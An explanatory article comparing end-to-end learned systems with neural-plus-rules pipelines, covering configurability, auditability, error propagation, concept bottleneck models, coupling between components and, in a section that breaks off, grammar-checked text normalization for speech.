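# End-to-end learned systems and neural-plus-rules pipelines: accuracy, configurability and auditability

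## Two ways to build a system that perceives and decides

A system that perceives and decides takes in raw data, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a paragraph of text, and returns a decision. Self-driving cars, content filters and customer-service chatbots are examples. Engineers build such systems in two main ways. They train an **end-to-end system** as a whole to map raw input to final output, with no separately written decision rules. In a **neural-plus-rules pipeline**, a learned component turns the input into an intermediate description, and hand-written rules turn that description into a decision. People can read these rules and change them in minutes, but the pipeline is often less accurate because the rules can't use information that the description leaves out.

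### A camera gate, built both ways

Suppose a car park has a camera at its gate. The owner's policy is to admit only vehicles with a permit on the windscreen.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a photograph as a grid of brightness values, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic controlled by the weights, and produces a score, in this example for "open". Training sets the weights. Engineers collect thousands of photographs of arriving vehicles and label each one "open" or "closed". A program runs each photograph through the network, compares the score with the label, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the network gives the right answer for most photographs, including new ones. **Retraining** means changing the weights later with new data or rewards. It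 includes lighter forms such as fine-tuning, which adjusts the existing weights using a smaller set of examples.

That network, wired to the barrier, is the end-to-end gate, and nobody can point to the part of it that checks for a permit. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the same difficulty with a network trained at NVIDIA to steer a car from camera images. The network had about 250,000 weights and learned from some 72 hours of human driving. The researchers intended the early layers to pick out features of the road and the last layers to steer, but they could not clearly separate the two functions.

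For the pipeline, engineers train a network on different labels: the type of vehicle, and whether it shows a permit. Its output might be `vehicle = delivery van, permit = no`. This is the **interface**, the information that passes from the learned component to the rules. A hand-written rule is an instruction from a person that the computer carries out literally:

```
if permit == yes:  open
else:              closed
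```

These two lines are the gate's **rule layer**, the part of a system that people write and edit directly as code, grammar, logic or parameters.

### Changing the policy

Suppose the owner now wants to let delivery vans in without a permit. In the pipeline, a programmer edits one line:

```
if permit == yes or vehicle == "delivery van":  open
```

Five vehicle types and two permit values give only ten possible descriptions, so a test can run through all of them in well under a second. The network is unchanged and makes the same mistakes as before, but some of them now matter more. Mistaking a camper for a delivery van made no difference under the old policy but opens the gate under the new one, so a careful programmer would also test the network on some photographs of campers.

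The end-to-end gate needs much more. The label on every photograph of a van without a permit is now wrong, and since nobody recorded which photographs show vans, somebody has to look. Then come new labels, a new round of training and a check of everything, because the weights that handle vans also handle motorcycles. Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out, such flips turn up even when average accuracy improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as

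NFR = Pr[new model wrong | old model right].

Suppose the engineers test both versions of the gate on 1,000 photographs whose correct answer is the same under the new policy. The old network gets 950 right and the new one 970. Those 970 could include 940 that the old network also got right and 30 that it got wrong. Ten vehicles that used to get the right decision would then no longer get it, a rate of 10/950, or about 1.1%. Engineers who compared only the average accuracy would miss these ten errors.

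The underlying problem is **coupling**, which means that changing one component alters how well another works. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) argues that training a system end to end builds coupling into it, and describes the problem with an older engineering slogan, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper is a design proposal and reports no measurements.

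A system is **configurable** if an edit can change its behaviour in an intended way, without retraining. The pipeline gate is configurable only for policies that its interface can express. If the owner wants to admit electric vans and turn away diesel ones, editing the rule won't be enough, because the description has no entry for engine type. The pipeline then needs new labels and training too. General-purpose models are reducing that work. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compared specially trained perception networks with large general-purpose models prompted for the description, and found that the advantage of special training shrank as the general models grew. With such a model in the gate, adding engine type could require only a new question and a test of how well the model answers it from a photograph.

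### What an auditor may want

A system is **auditable** if an outsider can read the rule in force, trace a decision to it, and test that the rule produced the decision. These abilities are separate. If a driver complains about being turned away, an auditor can read the rule by opening the file, but needs a log entry such as `14:02, vehicle = car, permit = no, no rule matched, closed` to trace the decision.

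A readable rule file and a complete log don't prove that the rule moved the barrier. The installer could have wired an end-to-end network to the barrier and added another program that looks at each outcome afterwards and writes down whichever rule fits. A **rule-edit test**, which changes a written rule and checks whether decisions change as the new rule requires, would expose this arrangement. For example, the auditor deletes the clause about delivery vans, sends a van without a permit to the gate, and checks whether the barrier still opens.

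Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built something close to that after-the-fact program and evaluated its rules. Liu trained eight small networks from different random starts on each of two toy control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and swinging up a two-jointed arm. A separate program recorded the networks' behavior without affecting it. The program divided each measured quantity, such as the angle of the pole, into four ranges, which gives 256 possible situations for the pole task. It recorded a rule of the form "in this situation, take this action" when a network had taken the action there at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits.

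Cryptographic hashes linked the log entries so that a later change to any of them would show. A checker re-ran the recorded steps in the simulator, and all of the nearly 2.9 million replay checks matched. When Liu altered a single value in a copy of one log, the checker rejected the copy at the first step.

Liu then compared two of the pole-balancing networks. Their rule lists had 77 situations in common and prescribed the same action in every one. Liu had predicted that networks with such similar rules would agree on most fresh states, but on 10,000 fresh states they chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what random choices between the two available actions would give. One likely reason is that the four ranges are coarse, so two networks can match on average within a situation while differing on most of the individual states inside it. Another is that each network almost always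 repeated one action in the states the other tended to visit. One of them chose the same action in 4,994 of 5,000. Liu does not determine which explanation is correct. Liu concludes that a perfect score on the integrity checks "certifies the artifact; it does not certify the policy".

Liu therefore advises against averaging the six properties into which the paper splits auditability: the integrity of the log, whether the log can be reconstructed exactly from its compressed form, how many situations the rules cover, whether networks with similar rules act alike, how well a policy assembled from several rule lists performs, and whether the estimates of each action's value are reliable.

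The study also includes a rough test of whether the rules affected performance. In one version of the pole task, Liu let matching rules override the network's own choice, and later ran the same trained networks with the override switched off. The average score fell from 271.6 to 225.1 out of 500, so the rules were making a difference. But one network's score rose from 96.1 to 486.4, which means the rules had been ruining a policy that worked. A log of matched rules would not have shown whether they were helping or hurting.

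This is weak evidence for any broad claim. The tasks are toy problems, the 51.4% comes from a single pair of networks, and Liu names the coarse ranges as a possible confounder of every result that depends on them. The main finding also concerns rules that a program inferred from behaviour. In the pipeline gate, the rule computes the decision, so tracing a decision to a rule is more informative, provided the auditor reads the file that is running and nothing later in the chain overrides the decision. Even then, the trace starts from the network's description, so if the network mistook a van for a car, the log will show the rule applied correctly to a car.

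### Rules as code, as text and as examples

Many real systems fall between the two gates. Andrej Karpathy, who once led AI at Tesla, has a scheme that helps to place them, summarised in duncan.dev's *Karpathy on Software 3.0 and LLMs as “people spirits”*. Software 1.0 is ordinary code, Software 2.0 is the weights of a neural network, and Software 3.0 is a network that people program in English. The van policy can be the line of code above, it can be present only in the labels of the training photographs, or it can be a sentence in the **system prompt**, "delivery vans may enter without a permit". The system prompt is the standing written instructions that a language model receives before the user's message (here, before each photograph).

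The sentence is as quick to edit as the code and easier for most people to read. But a model has to interpret it, so whether a camper with a courier's logo counts as a delivery van depends on the model's weights. Schuler and colleagues compare the three forms for an office assistant whose approval rules change. If the rules are in the weights, the company has to retrain and re-test the whole system. If they are in prompts, it edits the prompts but has no defined way to check the result. If they are in a separate, versioned file of constraints, it changes the version, tests at the boundary and can roll back.

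Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) treat the distinction as one of degree. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, they place interfaces on a scale from a network's internal numbers, through natural language, to formal logic. They also criticize improvised pipelines, in which errors pass from module to module with no guarantee about the system as a whole.

Engineers can also combine the two designs in a **hybrid system**, where a learned model proposes and written rules select, correct or veto, or the reverse. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such system for robotaxis. The components of its driving model undergo **joint training**, meaning that they train together and each adapts to the others. They exchange detailed numerical data internally, but the model also produces a readable list of objects and road features. A separate layer checks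 each planned path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so an outsider who could read the constraints would still not know everything about how it checks a path.

### The case for each design

The classic argument for end-to-end training is that people choose poor intermediate steps. Bojarski and colleagues wanted to avoid naming features such as lane markings and guard rails and then writing "if, then, else" rules about them. People pick such features because they are easy to understand, but they may not be the best ones for steering. In a network trained as a whole, every part adjusts to improve the final result. The team's car steered itself for about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

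Tesla makes the same argument today and adds one about values. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's self-driving software, says that drivers constantly make small judgments, such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to get around a puddle. He argues that these judgments are hard to write as rules but that a network can learn them from human driving.

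A historical argument lies behind both. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reviewed 70 years of AI research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers build what they know into a system, and it helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. Sutton's examples are chess, where massive search beat Kasparov in 1997; Go, some twenty years later; speech recognition, where statistical methods beat those based on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract; and computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones such as edges. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) agrees with Sutton, although it relies on grammar rules and logic itself. It attributes the defeat of earlier rule-based methods to labour: linguists had to write every rule by hand, so coverage grew only as fast as they could work.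 *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) contrasts Sutton's view with that of Goyal and Bengio, who hold that a system needs some built-in structure to cope reliably with unfamiliar situations, and that scale alone does not supply it.

Sutton's argument applies more strongly to the pipeline gate's interface than to its admission policy. All of Sutton's examples concern knowledge of how something works, and the interface depends on such knowledge, since somebody decided in advance that vehicle type and permit are what matter in a photograph. The admission policy is the owner's choice, so a system could not learn it from any number of photographs before the owner had made it. The game programs show the same division. AlphaGo learned which moves are good, while the rules of Go, as Chiatti and colleagues note, fixed which moves it could consider.

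Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), who defend pipelines in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, start from that kind of choice, using the speed of a car on a residential street lined with parked vehicles. Driving slower is safer for a child who runs out but delays everyone behind. They want this trade-off to be explicit so that regulators can have a say in it, and they want engineers to be able to fix a repeatable mistake at once without making the rest of the system worse. They also doubted that end-to-end driving would become reliable enough, citing a Tesla demonstration with roughly one failure an hour. That figure is now three years old, and both men lead Mobileye, which sells the engineered kind of system. For research systems, *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds a practical advantage: the same description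 can feed several reasoning programs, so engineers can pick the one that suits the task.

Waymo has moved a long way towards end-to-end learning but has not adopted it fully. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company dismisses its early collection of specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" and prefers to let data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. But it refuses to put a car on the road without the separate checking layer. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, and presents the dispute as unresolved.

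Schuler and colleagues want more written constraints in AI systems, but they concede the other side's main point, that training everything together can give higher raw performance precisely because it exploits the coupling that makes such systems hard to change. They assume that engineers will divide a system somewhere, and ask where a boundary's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

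## What splitting a system does to its accuracy

Splitting a system loses accuracy because the interface between the parts leaves out information, but it can also gain some because separate parts are often easier to train than one large system. The loss can be derived with a short mathematical argument, while the gain depends on the task, the data and the training method, and researchers have spent a decade working out when to expect it.

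### What the interface leaves out

Call the raw input x, the correct answer y and the interface z. The learned component computes z = g(x), and the rule layer computes an answer h(z). The whole pipeline therefore computes h(g(x)), which is one particular function of x. An end-to-end system could in principle compute that function too, along with many others that no rule could compute from z alone. So its best choice can't be worse than the pipeline's best choice:

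min over f of Pr[f(x) ≠ y] ≤ min over h of Pr[h(g(x)) ≠ y]

The left side is the lowest error achievable from the raw input, and the right side is the lowest error achievable from the interface. They are equal when all inputs with the same description z have the same best answer.

Suppose the owner of the camera gate wants to admit only vehicles with a current permit. This year's permits are blue and last year's are green, but the interface still has only `permit = yes` or `permit = no`, so the rule must treat all permit holders alike. Of 1,000 arriving vehicles, 400 have no permit, 540 have a blue one and 60 have a green one. The most accurate rule possible opens for all 600 permit holders and wrongly admits the 60 with green permits, an error rate of 6%.

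A network that works from the whole photograph can use the colour. Say that glare hides the colour on one permit in ten, or 54 blue permits and 6 green ones. The network does best to open for all 60 of these as well, which is wrong for the 6 green ones, an error of 0.6%. Adding an interface entry, `colour = blue, green or unclear`, and one more line to the rules will close the gap between 6% and 0.6%, but better permit detection won't.

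Dropping a cue does not reduce accuracy if the cue never changes the best decision. Mud on the bodywork might double the chance that a permit has expired, from 10% to 20%, but the best decision for a muddy vehicle with a permit would still be to open. An interface with no entry for mud therefore loses information about y without losing accuracy.

The inequality compares ideal systems, and no real system is ideal. Limited data and imperfect training add something on top:

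actual error = lowest reachable error + excess error

A pipeline can't do better than an end-to-end system on the first term, but it can on the second. It is more accurate whenever its gain on the second term exceeds its loss on the first.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose a system has five stages, each right 98% of the time, and the final answer is right only if all five are. If the stages make mistakes independently, the system is right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904).

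Errors in real stages are not independent, mainly because the same difficult inputs cause several stages to fail. A photograph taken at night, for example, may cause errors in both the vehicle detector and the permit detector. If all five stages failed on exactly the same 2% of inputs, the system would be right 98% of the time. Some mistakes are also harmless, such as mistaking a camper for a van under the gate's first policy.

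*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves a limit on the error of models that produce an answer step by step. If engineers measure each step's error while giving it the correct results of the earlier steps, the error of the final answer is at most the sum of the step errors. Five stages with 2% error each can therefore give at most 10% error, slightly more than the 9.6% expected if their errors were independent. The limit holds because every stage receives correct input until an earlier one makes a mistake, so the final answer can be wrong only if some stage fails on correct input.

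When a rule checks many conditions, small error rates in detecting each condition can produce a large error rate in the final decision. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) studied models that check completed Sudoku boards from images. A board is valid if each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 blocks contains every digit exactly once, so there are 27 conditions, and an error on any one of them is enough to reject a valid board. If these errors are independent and each occurs with probability ε, the chance of rejecting a valid board is 1 − (1 − ε)^27, which is 24% when ε is 1% and 56% when ε is 3%. In the experiment, cutting the image resolution from 50 pixels per cell to 10 made each detector only a few percentage points less accurate, but raised the share of boards with at least one wrong condition from a quarter to more than half.

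### When a split needs less data

The split models still did far better than the end-to-end network at judging whether Sudoku boards were valid. Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 boards and let each model decline to judge some of them, but required it to be right on 99% of those it did judge. On the legible images, the end-to-end network could judge only 2.6% of the boards, while a model that first detected the 27 conditions and then combined them could judge about 80%, before any human help. They suggest this is probably because the end-to-end network has to learn the whole idea of validity at once from "valid" and "invalid" labels. Sudoku suits a split unusually well because the 27 conditions define a valid board, so no necessary information is lost between the two steps. Skirzyński and colleagues expect the result to carry over to document checking, where a valid form also has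 to meet many conditions together.

The best-known theoretical argument for splitting is in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the two heads of Mobileye. It starts from the difficulty of showing that a very safe system is safe. Engineers trying to tell a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that fails twice would expect to go through half a billion cases before seeing one failure of the worse system. Confirming a failure rate of ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, and training such a system probably takes far more.

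Splitting the failure into parts offers a way round this. A car with separate modules for detecting vehicles and for reacting to them hits another vehicle only if two things happen together: the detector misses a vehicle (call this A), and that vehicle is in a dangerous position (call this B). Then

Pr[A and B] = Pr[B] × Pr[A given B] ≤ c × Pr[A] × Pr[B]

where c measures how much more likely the detector is to miss a vehicle when it is in a dangerous position. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think c is small here, because dangerous vehicles are close and easy to see. With more conditions, such as a radar that also has to miss the vehicle, the product shrinks quickly. Three conditions that each occur once in a million cases, with c = 1.1, give a failure rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

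The saving in data is also large. If engineers test a million cases and see no failure, they can use the paper's formula to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 2 in 100,000. If they instead check the same million cases for three separate conditions and see none of them, the upper bound on the probability of all three occurring together is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The argument depends on c, which a modest sample can't establish. If a camera and a radar each fail once in a million cases, but always in the same snowstorms, they also fail together once in a million cases, and multiplying their failure rates understates the joint rate by a factor of a million. To measure the joint rate, engineers would need to collect joint failures, which are as rare as the accidents they hope to rule out. The two researchers also assume that almost no failures occur while every module works correctly.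 Their example is a sudden tyre explosion, but an interface that omits a necessary cue also causes such failures.

The multiplication also depends on redundancy, meaning that several things must all go wrong before the system fails. In the five-stage chain above, one mistake is enough to cause a failure, so the errors add. Wies and colleagues point out that the 2016 result is about verifying a system and doesn't settle whether splitting a system makes it easier to train.

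### When a split trains more reliably

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) studied the gradient, the calculation used in training to determine which way to adjust each weight. On their test problems, gradients were noisier and less informative when they trained the whole system at once than when they trained its parts. As the problems grew, end-to-end training stopped making any progress.

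Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, produced the same kind of breakdown with very small networks. The basic module has 94 weights. It receives a number from 1 to 10, passes it through only four internal units and has to output the same number. One module learns this easily. When Glasmachers stacked several modules and trained them together, each extra module multiplied the training time by roughly ten. With five modules, 8 out of 10 runs hit the limit of a billion gradient computations without solving the task.

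The next test used a network that recognises handwritten digits and gets about 99.3% right by itself. The stacked modules sat on top of it and only had to pass its answer along. With two modules, only 3 of 10 runs learned to recognise all ten digits. With four, no part of the system learned, including the layers nearest the image. While every module is still close to random, none receives a useful signal about how to change.

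A third experiment is closer to a system that perceives and then decides. A simulated robot had to plan five moves across a small grid using two learned parts, one that predicted the effect of each move and one that chose the moves. When the two parts were trained together, they succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot only turned on the spot, which avoided penalties. Each part learned without trouble when the other was already good, so training the predictor first and the chooser second solved the problem.

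Glasmachers calls these examples "somewhat contrived" and doesn't claim to have a general replacement for end-to-end training. That caution was justified, since networks far larger than these now train end to end, and Waymo trains the components of its driving model jointly. The experiments show that end-to-end training can fail on a simple task, but they don't show that it will fail on a useful one.

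Later theoretical work showed more precisely how intermediate labels help. Wies and colleagues studied a task called parity: given a string of bits, say whether the number of 1s among a hidden half of them is odd or even. Knowing most of the hidden positions doesn't help, because one missing bit can reverse the answer, so training on final answers alone gives almost no sign of progress. They proved that a simple network can learn the task efficiently if the training data also show the parity of smaller groups of bits. They also proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, that some tasks can be learned with intermediate labels but not by any efficient method without them. As a practical parallel, they cite earlier work in which a language model added eight-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy when trained on written-out steps and about 35% without them.

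*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how much more data a learner needs when it sees only final answers instead of every step. The model it studies applies the same function T times, adding one symbol each time, and the last symbol is the answer. If the learner sees only answers, the number of training examples needed grows at most in proportion to T, and for some families of functions it grows that fast. If the learner sees every step, the number grows no faster than the logarithm of T. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) improves the second result, showing that the number doesn't depend on T at all when every step is visible. It also shows that with answers only, almost any rate of growth between constant and proportional to T occurs for some family of functions.

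In this setting, hiding the steps multiplies the data requirement by at most a factor of order T, much less than the exponential gap of 2016. Computation can increase far more. Joshi and colleagues show that finding a function that fits the final answers may be intractable even when it is easy with the steps visible. All these theorems describe what can happen for some family of functions, and nobody has shown that driving or content moderation belongs to a family where hiding the steps causes these problems. The theorems also measure data by the number of examples, although an example with T labelled steps takes more work to prepare than one with a single label.

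### Interfaces that people can read

The intermediate steps in these theorems need not mean anything to a person. A **concept bottleneck model** provides a direct test of intermediate steps that people can understand. Its first part predicts named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", from the input, and its second part predicts the answer from those concepts. Because both parts are learned, the model does not test hand-written rules.

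Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models for two tasks. One grades the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using some 36,000 knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists had recorded. The other names the species in a photograph of a bird, with 200 species and 112 concepts. The team trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's predictions. In joint training, both learn together to minimise

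error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. A very small λ turns the model into an end-to-end system whose "concepts" can mean anything.

| How the model was trained | Knee X-rays: root-mean-square error in the grade | Birds: species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End to end | 0.441 | 17.5% |
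| End to end, with concepts as extra training targets | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the X-rays, the readable interface did not reduce accuracy and may have raised it slightly. This fits the mathematics, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so the interface keeps nearly all the information that matters for it. With the interface, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays matched the end-to-end model trained on all of them. On the birds, the interface lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points.

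The model in the last row of the table learned to predict the concepts as a side task but didn't have to use them when naming the bird, and it made fewer naming errors than any other model. Some of the benefit of splitting evidently comes from the additional labels. An end-to-end system can use those labels too, but it can't provide concepts that a person can correct.

For a simplified linear version of the problem, Koh and colleagues worked out when a bottleneck should help. Let k be the number of concepts, d the number of values in the input, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the amounts of noise in the concepts and the answer. With plenty of data,

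excess error with bottleneck ÷ excess error without ≤ ((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) ÷ (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

If there are 10 concepts and 1,000 input values, and the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the answer, the ratio is at most 0.1. A short list of clearly defined concepts can remove most of the excess error if the list is complete.

A readable interface also lets people correct the system while it is in use. A radiologist who sees that the model has labelled an image flaw as a bone spur can change that entry and let the second part recalculate. Replacing two of the ten concepts with their true values cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave slightly worse results without corrections but the best results once all ten concepts were correct, because its second part had learned from true concepts. These figures assume that the person never makes a mistake. Skirzyński and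 colleagues found that the benefit of corrections depends heavily on the type of mistake. They compared a simulated expert with a language model, both right on about 80% of concepts. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's 11%, because the language model's answers were guesses on the concept that most often needed correcting.

### Missing concepts and leaks

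That comparison comes from a second set of experiments, in which models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types. Skirzyński and colleagues wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, so they knew which body parts mattered. An end-to-end network got 88% right. A concept bottleneck model with the correct list of concepts got 84.5% right, and 92% after someone corrected all its concept predictions.

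They then gave the model a more realistic list, the one that annotators would draw up from a limited sample. The sample contained six of the ten foot shapes, so the list had entries for those six and no general entry for pointed or flat feet. The model got 77.6% right. Correcting every concept raised this to 85.7%, which was still below the end-to-end network. For robots with an unfamiliar foot shape, every foot entry was correctly "no", so the list gave the model no information about whether the foot was pointed. As with the green permit, corrections couldn't supply this information because the list had no entry for it.

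Engineers can recover some of this accuracy by passing more information about each concept. One variant passes a string of learned numbers for each concept instead of a single yes or no, and it got 85.8% right with the incomplete list. People can't interpret those numbers, so an auditor can no longer learn everything the decision depends on from the list of concepts.

Extra information can pass between the parts unintentionally, which researchers call **leakage**. A concept detector usually outputs a score, such as 0.83 for "pointed foot". During training, the second part can learn that 0.83 and 0.91 tend to go with different answers, for reasons unrelated to feet. The score then carries information besides whether the foot is pointed.

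Skirzyński and colleagues tested for this by rounding every concept score to the yes or no it already implied, so that 0.83 became 1. In models trained on automatically produced concept labels, rounding lowered accuracy by about as much as putting in the true values did, even though it changed none of the yes-or-no answers. One model's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after they corrected all its concepts. They saw the same drop on two real datasets. Models trained on accurate labels gained more from true values than from their own rounded answers, so careful labelling seems to limit the problem.

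If a hand-written rule accepts only a yes or a no, extra information can't leak through the scores, but the system loses any accuracy that the leak provided. Koh and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they passed probabilities instead of raw scores to the second part of their joint bird model. Its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections by hand worked better. They suspected that the change made training harder, so the cause of the higher error is uncertain.

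### Replacing one part and keeping the rest

If the interface keeps its meaning, engineers can replace the component on one side of it without changing the other. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw and colleagues, 2018) describes an eye-scan system built this way. A first network turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a recommendation on how urgently the patient should see a specialist. Scans from a different make of scanner look different, but the tissue map means the same thing, so the team had to retrain only the first network to support a new scanner.

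The second stage of this system is learned, so a doctor can inspect the tissue map but can't read or edit the rule that turns it into a referral recommendation. The system is good evidence for a stable interface, but it provides no evidence about a hand-written rule layer.

A boundary also helps engineers find which part made a mistake. Sun, Carlson and colleagues (2022), in *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction*, built an agent at Meta that follows typed commands in a world of coloured blocks. Neural networks interpret the commands and find the objects, and hand-written scripts carry out the moves. After each command, crowd workers who knew nothing about the design answered questions such as whether the agent had understood the command and found the right object. Their answers determined which network got new training data, and both networks improved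 over repeated rounds. When workers reported a language mistake, they were right 89% of the time, but they reported only about 43% of the language mistakes.

### Coupling

Replacing one part of a system, even with a better one, is safe only if the other parts have not been adjusted to compensate for the old part's faults. Suppose a car's detector underestimates distances by 10%. Engineers adjust the braking rule on a test track until the car behaves well, and the final rule is to brake when the estimated distance to a stopped vehicle falls below 27 metres, which is actually 30 metres. Later, another team installs a detector that estimates distances correctly. The car now brakes at 27 metres, which is 3 metres too late.

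*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes this problem with the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything." In the extreme case, teams keep adding models that correct the output of earlier models, until nobody can improve any single part without making the whole system worse. Waymo's recall over stopped school buses is an example from public roads.

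Learned parts can come to depend on one another without anyone adjusting them by hand. In *Towards Modular Machine Learning Pipelines*, Modi, Kaur and colleagues (2023) point out that a pipeline's design implies a division of labour that ordinary training does not enforce. Their remedy, developed at Microsoft, adds a penalty to the training objective that discourages this dependence, so that teams can afterwards train each part separately.

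Joint training tends to improve accuracy because each part learns to compensate for the weaknesses of the others. In the bird models, it cut the error from about 24% to 19.9%, but corrections by hand then worked less well than with independent training. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight in a jointly trained X-ray model, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. Developers of content-moderation models also use joint training.

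*Learning Pipelines with Limited Data and Domain Knowledge* (Sachan, Dubey and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that converts diagrams from physics textbooks into logical statements. Learned detectors and existing software find lines, text and objects, and hand-written rules such as "an arrow is three lines that meet at a point, with the longest in the middle" assemble them. Joint training adjusted the weight given to each rule and detector but left the rules themselves unchanged. The jointly trained system scored 0.74 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and incorrect statements, while versions built stage by stage scored between 0.55 and 0.66. Much of this lead may have come from extra data, because the joint system also learned from unlabelled diagrams and scored only 0.58 without them.

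Coupling can also mislead someone who edits the rule layer. In the robot experiments, the detector for knees did no better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined a practitioner who notices that both types of robot have knees and forbids the model from counting knees as evidence against one type. This edit raised accuracy because the model stopped relying on a concept it couldn't detect. But people could then gain only 1 or 2 points by correcting the concepts, compared with about 8 before, so the edited model was less accurate than the original once they had made all their corrections.

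### Learned rules against an end-to-end baseline

In *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026) measured how accurate a system is when it learns readable rules instead of having people write them. Each input was a row of eight handwritten digits, all 1s and 2s, representing eight true-or-false facts. A hidden list of prioritised rules determined the right answer. The system started with no rules and an untrained network. In each generation, a program made copies of the system with small changes to the rules, trained every copy, and kept one of the best. Over 150 runs covering 30 hidden rule lists, the median final system was right about 99% of the time.

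Coupling also caused trouble here. Some runs added a rule of the form "if these facts are all true, answer yes", and the network then learned to label every digit a 1. The rule always applied, so the system always answered yes, and it scored well enough to survive because many of the correct answers were yes. Most runs eventually escaped, one of them after about 18 generations. Until then, the rule was readable but relied on labels that gave no information about the digits.

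For comparison, the team trained an end-to-end network with the same image-processing layers directly on the answers. Its median accuracy was above 98%. It required training one network for 100 passes through the data, while the evolving system required many networks in each of up to 500 generations. Thoma and colleagues acknowledge that the end-to-end network did as well or better with much less computation, and describe the difference as a tradeoff for interpretability. The end-to-end network was not fully reliable either, since some of its runs failed to learn.

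Most of that computation goes into searching for rules. Eight true-or-false facts contain everything needed for the answer, so the interface could not reduce accuracy, and a person who already knew the rules could have typed them in without any computation. The experiment is evidence against building a system with learned rules to improve accuracy. It is less relevant to a car park owner, a tax authority or a company that has already decided what its rules are.

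## Reading numbers and dates aloud: neural models checked by grammars

**Text normalization** is the step in which a speech system turns written forms like "£900", "6ft" or "3/4" into the words a person would say. Later components turn those words into sound. Any English speaker can say "£900" aloud, so engineers know most of the normalization rules before they start.

How a number or date should be read aloud depends on context. "3/4" is "three quarters" in a recipe, "March fourth" in an American diary, "the third of April" in a British one and "three out of four" in a film review. *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (Zhang, Sproat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 123, which is "one hundred twenty three" before "pages" but "one twenty three" before "King Ave".

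Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A system that reads "45 km" as "forty five kilometer" still gives the listener the right distance, but if it reads "thirty five kilometers", the listener gets the wrong distance and can't tell. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake that changes the message in this way an **unrecoverable error**.

### Writing the rules by hand

Google's Kestrel system consists mostly of hand-written grammars and works in two stages. One grammar finds the amounts, dates and other special forms in a sentence and converts each to a standard notation, so that "$30" becomes something like `currency: USD, amount: 30`. A second grammar turns this into "thirty dollars".

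A compiler converts each grammar into a **finite-state transducer**, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow reads part of the input and writes part of the output. For "5kg", one arrow reads "5" and writes "five", and the next reads "kg" and writes "kilograms". Each complete path from the start state to an end state gives one way to say the input aloud. In a weighted transducer, each arrow also has a weight, and the program chooses the path with the lowest total weight.

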